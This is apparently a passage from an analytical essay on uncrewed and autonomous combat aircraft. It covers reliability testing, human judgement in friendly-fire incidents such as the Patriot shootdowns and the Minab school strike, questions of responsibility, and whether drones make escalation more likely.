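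A small error in calculating an aircraft's balance can have a large effect. To use invented numbers, if the software misplaces the centre of gravity of a four-tonne aircraft by ten centimetres, the effect is like hanging an unexpected 400-kilogram weight a metre from the point of balance. The autopilot can correct part of the error as it senses the nose moving, but just after take-off the aircraft has little height to recover. General Atomics' statement does not describe what happened between the miscalculation and the crash.

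The faulty software flew the aircraft and had no part in choosing targets, so the crash does not show whether AI can tell friend from enemy. A pilot on board would have been in danger and might not have saved the jet, since the pilot would have been controlling it through the same kind of computer.

An autopilot fault in the YFQ-42A would not necessarily affect Anduril's CCA, which is a separate design. Buying both costs more than buying one, but makes a single error less likely to ground every CCA the Air Force owns. The benefit would shrink if both aircraft ran the same mission software.

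### What testing can establish

Engineers can limit these risks by testing, and a simple formula gives the number of tests they need. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives approximately

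*p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, testers can be 95 percent confident after 300 flights without a crash that the true crash rate is below 1 percent. If the new autopilot had made 43 flights without a crash, they could have ruled out only rates above about 7 percent. With one crash in 43, the limit rises to about 11 percent.

The table applies the rule to figures from the convoy calculation and the accident statistics, as well as to a 1 percent crash rate.

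| Claim | Testing needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| An aircraft crashes on fewer than 1% of flights | 300 flights |
| A follower truck averages more than 2,200 miles between halts | 6,600 miles |
| An aircraft has fewer Class A mishaps per hour than the F-16 | 229,000 flight hours |

The truck test is easy, because five trips by the 15-follower convoy without a halt would be enough. Completing the aircraft test before a war is close to impossible, because if the Air Force flew 150 CCAs for 100 hours a year each, it would need about 15 years without a serious accident. This evidence will accumulate slowly because the plan is to train mostly in simulators.

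Requiring a clean record over 229,000 hours also makes the test hard to pass. An aircraft exactly as safe as the F-16 would average three mishaps in that time and have only a 5 percent chance of having none. Testers can allow for a few mishaps if they fly for longer, but they can't get a reliable answer from a few dozen flights.

Changing the software complicates the count because, strictly, earlier flights are evidence only about the old version. Engineers can often show that a small correction leaves most of the code unaffected, so some of the earlier evidence still applies. But an air force that updates its aircraft's software every few weeks may never fly one version long enough to learn how often it fails.

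Simulators can run enough flights to test for a very low failure rate. A billion simulated flights at Saab's computing centre without a failure would put the upper limit on that rate at three in a billion, but only for the simulated aircraft in simulated conditions. If the simulator used the same wrong centre of gravity as the autopilot, every run could succeed and the real aircraft could still crash on its first take-off.

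The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the machine will operate. Three hundred flights over a quiet test range measure its reliability only in those conditions. An enemy who discovers a jamming signal or a decoy that defeats the software will use it as often as possible, so a failure that never occurred in testing could occur on most flights in the first week of a war. Testers can play the enemy to look for such weaknesses, but if they find none, they can't use the rule to estimate a failure rate from that result, because the next opponent won't choose tricks at random.

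## What human judgement contributes

Testers can't foresee every trick an enemy will use, so armed forces usually keep a person in charge of a weapon and rely on that person to notice when the software is wrong. Critics of uncrewed aircraft would rather have that person at the scene.

In this debate, human judgement means a person's assessment of whether, when and against whom to use force. Being in the cockpit helps with only some of what this requires. Someone has to notice when a situation isn't what the plan assumed, tell enemies from friends and civilians, and hold fire when in doubt. If an order stops making sense, they have to work out what the commander would want instead. Someone also has to answer for the result.

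| Part of judgement | Does being aboard help? | Can a remote person do it? | Could software do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an unfamiliar situation | Sometimes, and no link can fail | Yes, while the link works | Partly, but worst in conditions missing from its training |
| Telling friend, enemy and civilian apart | Little at fighter speed | Yes, often with longer to look | Better with a distinctive signal, such as a radar's, than with people |
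| Holding fire | It can hurt, because the crew may fear for their lives | Yes | Yes, if someone has specified when to hold |
| Adapting to a commander's intent | Mainly when the link fails | Yes, while the link works | Largely untested |
| Answering for the result | No | Yes | No |

### Two helicopters over Iraq

The F-15 pilots who shot down two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq in April 1994 had looked at their targets with their own eyes. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the helicopters were carrying officials through a no-fly zone. The crew of an AWACS, an early-warning radar aircraft, knew the helicopters were there, but the pilots didn't. The pilots picked up two radar contacts and tried and failed to identify them electronically. They reported the contacts to the AWACS twice, but nobody told them that friendly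 helicopters were nearby.

Each pilot then made a single pass, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, which carry weapons on their wings where the Black Hawks had fuel tanks. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman couldn't identify the helicopters but didn't say so. Each pilot fired one missile, and all 26 people aboard died.

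The Air Force's accident board blamed "a chain of events" that started with unclear guidance from headquarters and poor coordination between Army helicopters and Air Force flights, and ended with mistakes by the AWACS crew and the pilots. GAO found that the board's report left out a requirement that the pilots report any unknown aircraft to a command representative aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them. Officials told GAO that the helicopters had posed no threat and that the pilots had no reason to hurry. One official thought a rivalry with F-16 pilots might have made them rush.

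The pilots' direct view was brief and poor, and another pass might have prevented the attack. A slower drone with a good camera could have followed the helicopters for several minutes while its operators made enquiries. The AWACS already had electronic data on friendly aircraft near the reported contacts, so software that compared the two and sounded a warning might also have prevented the attack.

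### The bomb at Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, Canadian infantry were practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training camp near Kandahar in Afghanistan. Two American F-16 pilots returning from a long patrol saw the firing. Nobody had told them about the exercise. The weapons were no threat to aircraft at the F-16s' height, according to Canada's Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002).

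The lead pilot warned the other, Major Harry Schmidt, to make sure the people below weren't friendly. The AWACS controller told Schmidt to stand by and then to hold fire. About a minute later, according to a press timeline in Go Flight Medicine's *Tarnak Farm*, Schmidt reported what looked like artillery firing at the jets and said he was attacking in self-defence. His 500-pound bomb killed four soldiers and injured eight. Ten seconds after he reported a direct hit, the controller told the pilots that the troops were friendly.

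The Canadian board mainly blamed the two pilots. It concluded that "a longer, more patient look" from a safe distance should have shown them that nobody was attacking, though it also found weaknesses in how commanders coordinated aircraft with ground troops. PBS (2002) reported that a joint US-Canadian investigation recommended discipline for both pilots and some of their superiors. In 2004 an American general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* (2004), the general concluded that Schmidt had used self-defence as a pretext to attack what he had rashly decided was an enemy position.

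The person who could see the firing made the worst decision. The controller hadn't yet identified the troops either, but his order to hold fire would have left time to do so. A remote crew could have waited without danger to themselves. Software would presumably have followed the order to hold fire, but it would have followed a mistaken order to attack just as reliably.

### Arkin's case for restrained machines

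The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. His best-known reason is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot first at someone who might be armed, whereas a robot can wait until it is sure, because if it waits too long the army loses only a machine. Arkin adds that robots don't seek revenge for dead comrades, and that people under stress tend to ignore evidence that contradicts what they expect to see.

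Human judgement does not always protect civilians. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth said they had mistreated civilians.

Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders. The weapon may fire only if the orders require the attack and no rule forbids it. Arkin accepted that nobody could yet build a good enough machine, and he later supported a moratorium on such weapons until somebody could.

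A governor like this depends on the information it receives. If the sensors label a farmer as a fighter, an attack that kills him can pass every check. The law also forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm compared with their military value, and a programmer can't turn that into a number without making much of the moral decision in advance. Arkin can fairly reply that soldiers also misidentify people and misjudge proportion, and that he only claims machines could do better than soldiers.

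But his argument about self-protection supports removing the crew at least as much as it supports autonomy, because a Reaper crew has no need to protect itself either. If a lack of fear produces restraint, remote operators should already show it.

### Drone crews in Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan was a rough test, because American drone crews and fighter pilots were attacking targets there at the same time. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, studied air attacks carried out there between mid-2010 and mid-2011 for the US military. A drone attack was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as an attack by a crewed aircraft, according to Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*, which describes an article Lewis wrote with Sarah Holewinski of the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

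Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) quotes a Guardian report that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties than crewed fighters. This figure is easy to misread without the per-attack comparison in Lewis's unclassified summary, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. Drone attacks harmed civilians more often than attacks by crewed aircraft, but when an attack did harm civilians, the number of people hurt was about the same for both.

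Suppose crewed aircraft made 1,000 attacks and harmed civilians in 1 percent of them, while drones made 200 and harmed civilians in 10 percent. The rate for drones would be ten times as high, but they would have harmed civilians in only twice as many attacks (20 compared with 10).

Lewis used classified data, according to an article archived by Airwars, so nobody outside the government can replace those invented numbers with real ones. Outsiders can't tell whether the drone figure is based on hundreds of attacks or a few dozen, or whether the two kinds of aircraft flew similar missions. Drones may have pursued individuals in villages more often, for example, while jets answered calls from troops under fire. The study also came after new measures to reduce civilian casualties from air operations, and crewed units may have adopted them sooner.

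Lewis himself doesn't blame the aircraft. In a 2014 paper summarised by CNA, he argues that planning and training also affect civilian harm, and that the military had failed to address them for drones. His figures for the separate American drone campaign in Pakistan, drawn from public data, fit that explanation. Strikes there became less likely to harm civilians over several years, though about 8 percent still did after 2011, with a sharp fall in 2013. Better procedures are a more likely cause of that improvement than better aircraft.

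Despite its secrecy, the Afghan study seriously weakens the claim that distance from danger is enough to produce restraint. The drone crews could watch for hours and had no reason to fear for their lives, yet they did worse. The study isn't evidence about autonomous weapons, because people made the decisions in both groups.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

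Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic challenge, most likely because its identification equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

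The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes. The Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had trained to react quickly and "trust the Patriot system", and had little practice at spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about other aircraft nearby. If they had waited before firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) says US Central Command reported no negligence and found that the crew had followed the rules.

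The Patriot crew were with their weapon, but they saw the Tornado only as a symbol on a screen. They were also under pressure to protect themselves, which Arkin wants to remove. If nobody had been at the battery, a commander could have risked waiting a little longer.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the crews of two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each crew's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

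*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. John Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led a study of the shootdowns. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then created a false missile track. An officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit White's jet.

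The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, a safeguard designed to give people more control led to the launch, because the officer using it had forgotten, or never knew, what the machine would do next.

### Why supervisors fail to step in

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it enough. It includes following bad advice and overlooking a problem because the computer hasn't raised an alarm. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task with or without a computer aid. Those with the aid missed about 40 percent of the events it failed to point out, while those without it missed about 3 percent of the same events.

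Supervising a machine also weakens the skills a person needs to correct it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". A general described the work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon becomes fully automated when its crew is poorly trained, whatever the rules on human control.

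But the crews had some reason to trust the Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called its missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and probably stopped every one. In the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. Even a very accurate system will raise many false alarms when it sees so many friendly aircraft and so few enemies. If it detects every missile, the share of its alarms that are real is

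*m* ÷ (*m* + *f* × *e*),

where *m* is the number of enemy missiles, *f* is the number of friendly sorties and *e* is the chance that a sortie sets off a false alarm. The table uses the board's 41,000 sorties and assumed values for *e*, and adds an imaginary war with 900 missiles.

| Chance of a false alarm per sortie | Expected false alarms | Real alarms, 9 missiles | Real alarms, 900 missiles |
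|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 96% |

A Patriot operator who trains for a mass missile attack learns that nearly every alarm is real. In a war like the one in Iraq, the same software's alarms could be wrong more than four times out of five. The actual record was better, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory still called it unacceptable that 2 of the Patriots' 11 engagements (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft.

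An operator may also run out of time. Suppose it takes 40 seconds to look at a track's history, compare it with the flight plans and call headquarters, and the operator has 60 seconds to decide. The operator can check one alarm in time, but if three arrive together, the second check finishes after 80 seconds, which is too late. Somebody supervising several uncrewed aircraft could easily face this problem, and adding a "veto" button wouldn't solve it.

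Tighter human control can also weaken a defence. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles for the Patriot to intercept. He accepts that people can't keep up with a mass attack and that the machine must sometimes act alone. He recommends longer training on difficult cases, so that crews learn when to doubt the computer. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control.

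People without much automation made the opposite mistake in the same war. The board mentions an American aircrew that mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026 an airstrike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike but has not released the results, and CNN reported that the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

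Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The Chinese outlet Ifeng (2026), relaying American press reports, says that US intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts reportedly noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the company Palantir, to flag out-of-date information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

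Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not an inquiry's finding. If he and the press accounts are right, someone had the authority to reject the target but did not know the one fact that would have given them a reason to.

A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that a strike on a school in Iran exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't require the operator to know much about the target.

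Software could do this kind of checking by comparing old database entries with new satellite pictures at thousands of sites. Minab isn't evidence against this, because nobody seems to have made sure that any person or program was making the comparison. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Whether the new checks work is not yet public.

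### Orders that no longer fit

Officers usually explain the purpose of an order, known as the commander's intent, as well as the task, so that subordinates can adapt if circumstances change. Suppose a commander sends an aircraft to destroy a bridge before a column of tanks can use it. By the time the aircraft arrives, the tanks have crossed and the bridge is full of refugees. A pilot who understands the purpose would hold the bomb back and perhaps look for the tanks. A remote operator could do the same as long as the link to the aircraft worked. Software that only matched the bridge with a stored picture would destroy it.

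Engineers could program the aircraft to hold fire if it detects a crowd, but they can't write rules for changes nobody foresaw. The flight trials of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence on whether AI can handle such changes without rules, because the testers chose the opponent and set the goal in advance. A more useful trial would give an agent a mission and remove the reason for it halfway through. Language models can already interpret a commander's written instructions, so air forces could run such trials in a simulator at little cost.

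An enemy can cut remote operators off from their vehicles. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) ran tabletop battles between American and Russian forces with rules that allowed for jamming. The players often sent robotic vehicles ahead as bait. Remotely operated combat vehicles had clear disadvantages compared with both crewed and fully autonomous ones, and opponents found these easy to exploit. But the researchers had to assume how capable the autonomous vehicles would be, so the games can't show that software would have judged an unexpected situation well.

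In heavy jamming, then, a commander who wants an aircraft to adapt has to put a person aboard or trust the software.

### Who answers for the deaths

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in an article called "Killer Robots" (2007). In outline, it runs:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it.
2. A fully autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers and commanders neither control nor can reliably predict, so it is unfair to blame them for those choices.
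3. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, so it can't bear the responsibility either.
4. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control fully and are too young to take the blame. His argument doesn't apply to a Reaper, whose crew choose every target, or to a Collaborative Combat Aircraft that an operator orders to attack a particular jet.

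Many critics reject the second premise. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will go astray and is responsible for taking that risk, and these critics argue that an officer who uses an autonomous weapon is responsible in the same way. Sparrow thinks this reply gets weaker as the machine acts more autonomously. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), answer that the people who design, approve and use a weapon are responsible for keeping its risks at a tolerable level. If they have done that, a death may be nobody's fault, as when someone dies in an accident on a properly built bridge.

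Their answer works best when engineers can measure the risk. They can do that for a bridge, but an enemy who looks for ways to fool a weapon can make its error rate much higher than it was in testing. An officer who authorises the weapon anyway is at least responsible for that gamble.

Sparrow's argument also seems too strict if Arkin is right. Suppose an autonomous weapon reliably killed half as many civilians as human crews did. Refusing to use it would mean accepting extra deaths so that somebody could be blamed for them. Sparrow's defenders could respond that people take more care when they expect to answer for their mistakes, so losing that pressure might also cause deaths. How many is an empirical question, and the fratricide cases suggest that the pressure is often weak already.

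After the Black Hawk shootdown, the military investigated 14 officers. A court-martial tried and acquitted one, a member of the AWACS crew. Another received a reprimand as formal punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no action. The Air Force later barred both F-15 pilots from flying duties for three years. Central Command announced no discipline over the F/A-18, although Hawley says an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley thought a reprimand would have been unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, didn't hold the crews responsible either.

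Schmidt was easier to blame because he had ignored a direct order to hold fire. When a mistake passes through several people and a computer, each person can blame another or the computer. The nearest operator may also take the blame for a system he or she barely controlled, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

An armed force can reduce both problems if, before an autonomous attack begins, it names the officer who authorises it and limits the area, the time and the kinds of target. The officer can be far from the aircraft, but needs to see the test results, understand what the weapon will do without further orders, and be free to refuse.

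## Whether uncrewed forces make escalation more likely

An officer can answer for an attack but can't control how the enemy responds to it. Critics of uncrewed forces fear that they will lead governments into wars nobody intended. Supporters reply that a government can shrug off the loss of a machine more easily than the death of a crew. The dispute involves four separate claims:

- Leaders use force sooner when no crew is at risk.
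- Opponents are less likely to believe a threat made with empty aircraft.
- A country that loses a machine retaliates less than one that loses a crew.
- Machines that react to other machines can escalate a fight before people can intervene.

All four claims could be true at once. Only the claim about machines reacting to machines depends on autonomy. The other three apply to any uncrewed aircraft, even if people fly it remotely and decide on every shot.

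### Sending drones where crews would not go

In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked people to imagine a territorial dispute involving their own country or a close ally. Half answered questions about drones, and the other half the same questions about crewed aircraft. One question was whether to send the aircraft into the disputed area if there was a 50 percent chance that the enemy would shoot them down. According to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, almost 52 percent of the 259 Americans in the public sample approved of sending drones, and support "dropped by 10 percent" for crewed aircraft.

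The real gap may have been much wider. CNAS calls a 27-point gap on another question "much smaller" than this one, which makes sense only if support for sending crews fell a long way, perhaps *to* 10 percent. CNAS also questioned 263 people in India and 656 people with an interest in defence, nearly half of whom had served in the military. Both groups were also more willing to send drones than crews, but by smaller margins. The two public samples came from a website that pays people for small online tasks, so they don't represent either country's population.

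The safety of the crew may not be the only reason for the preference. In a separate poll described by CNAS (2016), 67 percent of respondents wrongly believed that drones were better able than crewed aircraft to survive in dangerous airspace.

Experts behaved similarly in a wargame CNAS held in October 2015, with four teams and 12 scenarios. CNAS's *Game of Drones* reports that teams flew drones over rivals' territory on missions they might not have attempted with pilots. One team, playing a major power, used drones to join a conflict that had little political support at home. CNAS didn't run the same scenarios without drones, so the game can't show how many of these missions would have gone ahead anyway.

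Governments seem to take more risks when they use drones. China routinely flies them near disputed islands in the East China Sea to challenge Japan's claims, and in 2025 Russia frequently flew them into NATO territory. The United States has carried out drone strikes in places where it probably wouldn't have used another weapon. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and Air Force reserve officer, calls this "moral hazard", meaning that leaders take more risks because they have less to lose if they fail. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says that countries are becoming willing to use military force in more situations.

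Removing the crew can also encourage restraint. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* suggests that forces protecting an uncrewed vehicle may accept a greater risk of attack before they fire, because no lives are immediately at stake. That could prevent some clashes, but the temptation to send the vehicle in the first place remains.

### Cheap threats

A government that threatens force hopes its opponent will back down without a fight. The opponent has reason to doubt the threat, because a bluffing government would make the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat is more convincing if it involves a loss or risk that a bluffer wouldn't accept. His examples include an army that burns the bridge behind it and a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

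Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, explains that American troops were stationed in Germany during the Cold War less to win a ground war than to ensure that a Soviet invasion would kill Americans and so draw the United States into the war. Drones could not have served this purpose, because destroying them would not have killed Americans.

A simple calculation shows why cost matters. Suppose a share *s* of governments are serious and all of them make the threat, while a share *b* of the bluffers make it too. The chance that a threat comes from a serious government is

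*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*).

If 30 percent of governments are serious, and 20 percent of bluffers would risk sending troops, 68 percent of threats made with troops are serious. If 90 percent of bluffers would send drones, only 32 percent of threats made with drones are serious. The opponent learns almost nothing from a drone threat, since it already knew that 30 percent of governments were serious.

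Crewed aircraft share some of this weakness. Post (2019) argues in *Flying to Fail* that mobilising air forces shows less resolve than other military moves because it involves smaller losses of life, money and political support, and adds less to the risk of a clash. By the same reasoning, mobilising uncrewed aircraft would show even less resolve, because no pilot is at risk.

Players in the 2015 wargame also thought drones signalled hesitation. When they needed to look determined, they tended to use traditional forces. In a maritime dispute, one team chose a crewed patrol plane because any move against it would more clearly make the other side the aggressor. In a later RAND wargame, crewed systems also seemed better for deterrence, though players didn't necessarily see replacing them with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to an ally.

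Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist, believes the traditional argument is out of date. Sending troops shows that a government is willing to start a fight, but not that its voters will tolerate years of casualties. A government with drones can threaten to keep attacking "all day long, with no risk to me", and the opponent has good reason to believe it.

Zegart surveyed 259 foreign officers who were studying at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. Her article *Cheap fights, credible threats* reports that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed. According to Stanford, her argument is about future drones that are essentially uncrewed fighters, used by a state that has them to threaten one that doesn't. It doesn't fit a confrontation between the United States and China, which both have drones and the means to shoot them down.

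Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain takes the opposite view in *Cheap Threats* (2016). She argues that American threats have become less convincing as drones, precision weapons and contractors have made war cheaper for the United States. By her count, 55 percent of American threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards.

Sechser points out in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that those percentages come from only 19 cases. He also doubts three of the Cold War successes, including a secret nuclear threat to China in 1953 that may never have reached Beijing. Counting these three as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to 27 percent, almost the same as the later rate.

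Sechser explains the failures differently. In 2011 President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, which gave its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, a clear signal that American commitment was limited.

Zegart and Chamberlain partly answer different questions. An opponent threatened with drone strikes can be fairly sure they will come, because even a weakly committed government can launch them at little risk to its own forces. It has much less reason to expect an invasion if the strikes fail. The threat should work when air strikes alone would do enough damage to make the opponent give in, but fail when the opponent thinks it can endure them. Collaborative Combat Aircraft fit this pattern only partly, because a government that sends them alongside crewed fighters still risks pilots.

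### Seven teams and one lost aircraft

The most direct evidence on retaliation comes from wargames held at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or with drones, and divided them into seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander how to respond.

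In the scenario, the United States supports a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls on Katunian territory. Lin-Greenberg told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone. He told the other three that it was an MC-12, a crewed aircraft, and that all four people aboard had died. He assigned the players at random and kept the rest of the scenario the same.

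| Recommendation | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Diplomacy, warnings or troop movements instead of strikes | 4 | 0 |

One team that lost a drone moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, planned fighter escorts for future drones and warned that it would strike if Katunia attacked again. The other two chose a diplomatic protest with a higher state of alert, and a show of force near the border.

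Of the three teams that lost a crew, two wanted to strike Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. They still tried to limit the damage. One chose a single missile site and planned to strike it from friendly airspace, and another chose aircraft hangars to reduce the risk of killing anyone.

The players' discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off".

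But most of the teams that lost a drone worried that doing nothing would make the United States look weak and invite more attacks. Their solutions could also have put people back in danger. If fighters had escorted the next drone, as one team planned, the next Katunian missile might have killed a pilot.

Seven teams are too few to reliably estimate the size of the effect, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but a rough check suggests that the result wasn't just luck. If three teams would have proposed strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that random assignment gave the crewed loss to exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven.

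It is less clear how far the result applies outside the game. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) explains that the players faced a single scripted scenario with no live opponent. They also had military backgrounds, while elected leaders make most decisions of this kind and have to think about voters.

The whole crew died in the games, so the games couldn't separate the effect of an attack on a crewed aircraft from the effect of the deaths. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American officers by varying whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

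The American public seems to feel the same way. In the CNAS survey, 64 percent of Americans would have shot down the rival's next aircraft, crewed or not, if the rival had shot down a crewed plane. Only 23 percent would have done so over a drone. But Indian respondents were much more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone, and the difference between their answers for drones and crewed planes was not statistically significant. CNAS suggests that the long conflict over Kashmir may have made them more used to border clashes. Respondents with military experience were also more willing than others to escalate over a drone. A government that expects a different rival to show the same restraint as the Americans surveyed could therefore be wrong.

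### Real shootdowns

Two Turkish shootdowns in 2015 came close to a natural experiment. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump wrote the next day that he had stopped a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, because the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump also said that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The case supports Lin-Greenberg's theory, but it also shows that the loss of an uncrewed aircraft nearly led to an air strike.

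Losing a crew doesn't always lead to retaliation. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed all 31 people aboard, the United States sent a large force to the region but did not strike.

More recent incidents mostly fit the pattern. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper over the Black Sea and forced it to crash. The United States protested but did not retaliate militarily. In 2025, NATO countries usually tried to shoot down the Russian drones that entered their territory. When three crewed Russian jets flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire. Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat in response.

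The Reapers that the Houthis shot down in spring 2025 and those that Iran destroyed in 2026 are weaker evidence. The United States was already fighting both opponents, so these cases can't show whether losing a drone would start a war. The war with Iran did show that losing a crewed aircraft can widen a fight, because the United States sent troops into Iran to rescue the F-15E's weapons officer, much as two of Lin-Greenberg's teams had wanted to do in Katunia.

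Drone losses may look less likely to cause escalation than they are if governments send drones mainly on missions that matter less to both sides. Lin-Greenberg replies that countries also use drones against powerful rivals and in disputes they care about. A government can hide the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crewed aircraft. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, which wrecked a summit between the two countries' leaders. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would probably have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because neither side would have wanted to mention it.

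### Why rivals may shoot sooner

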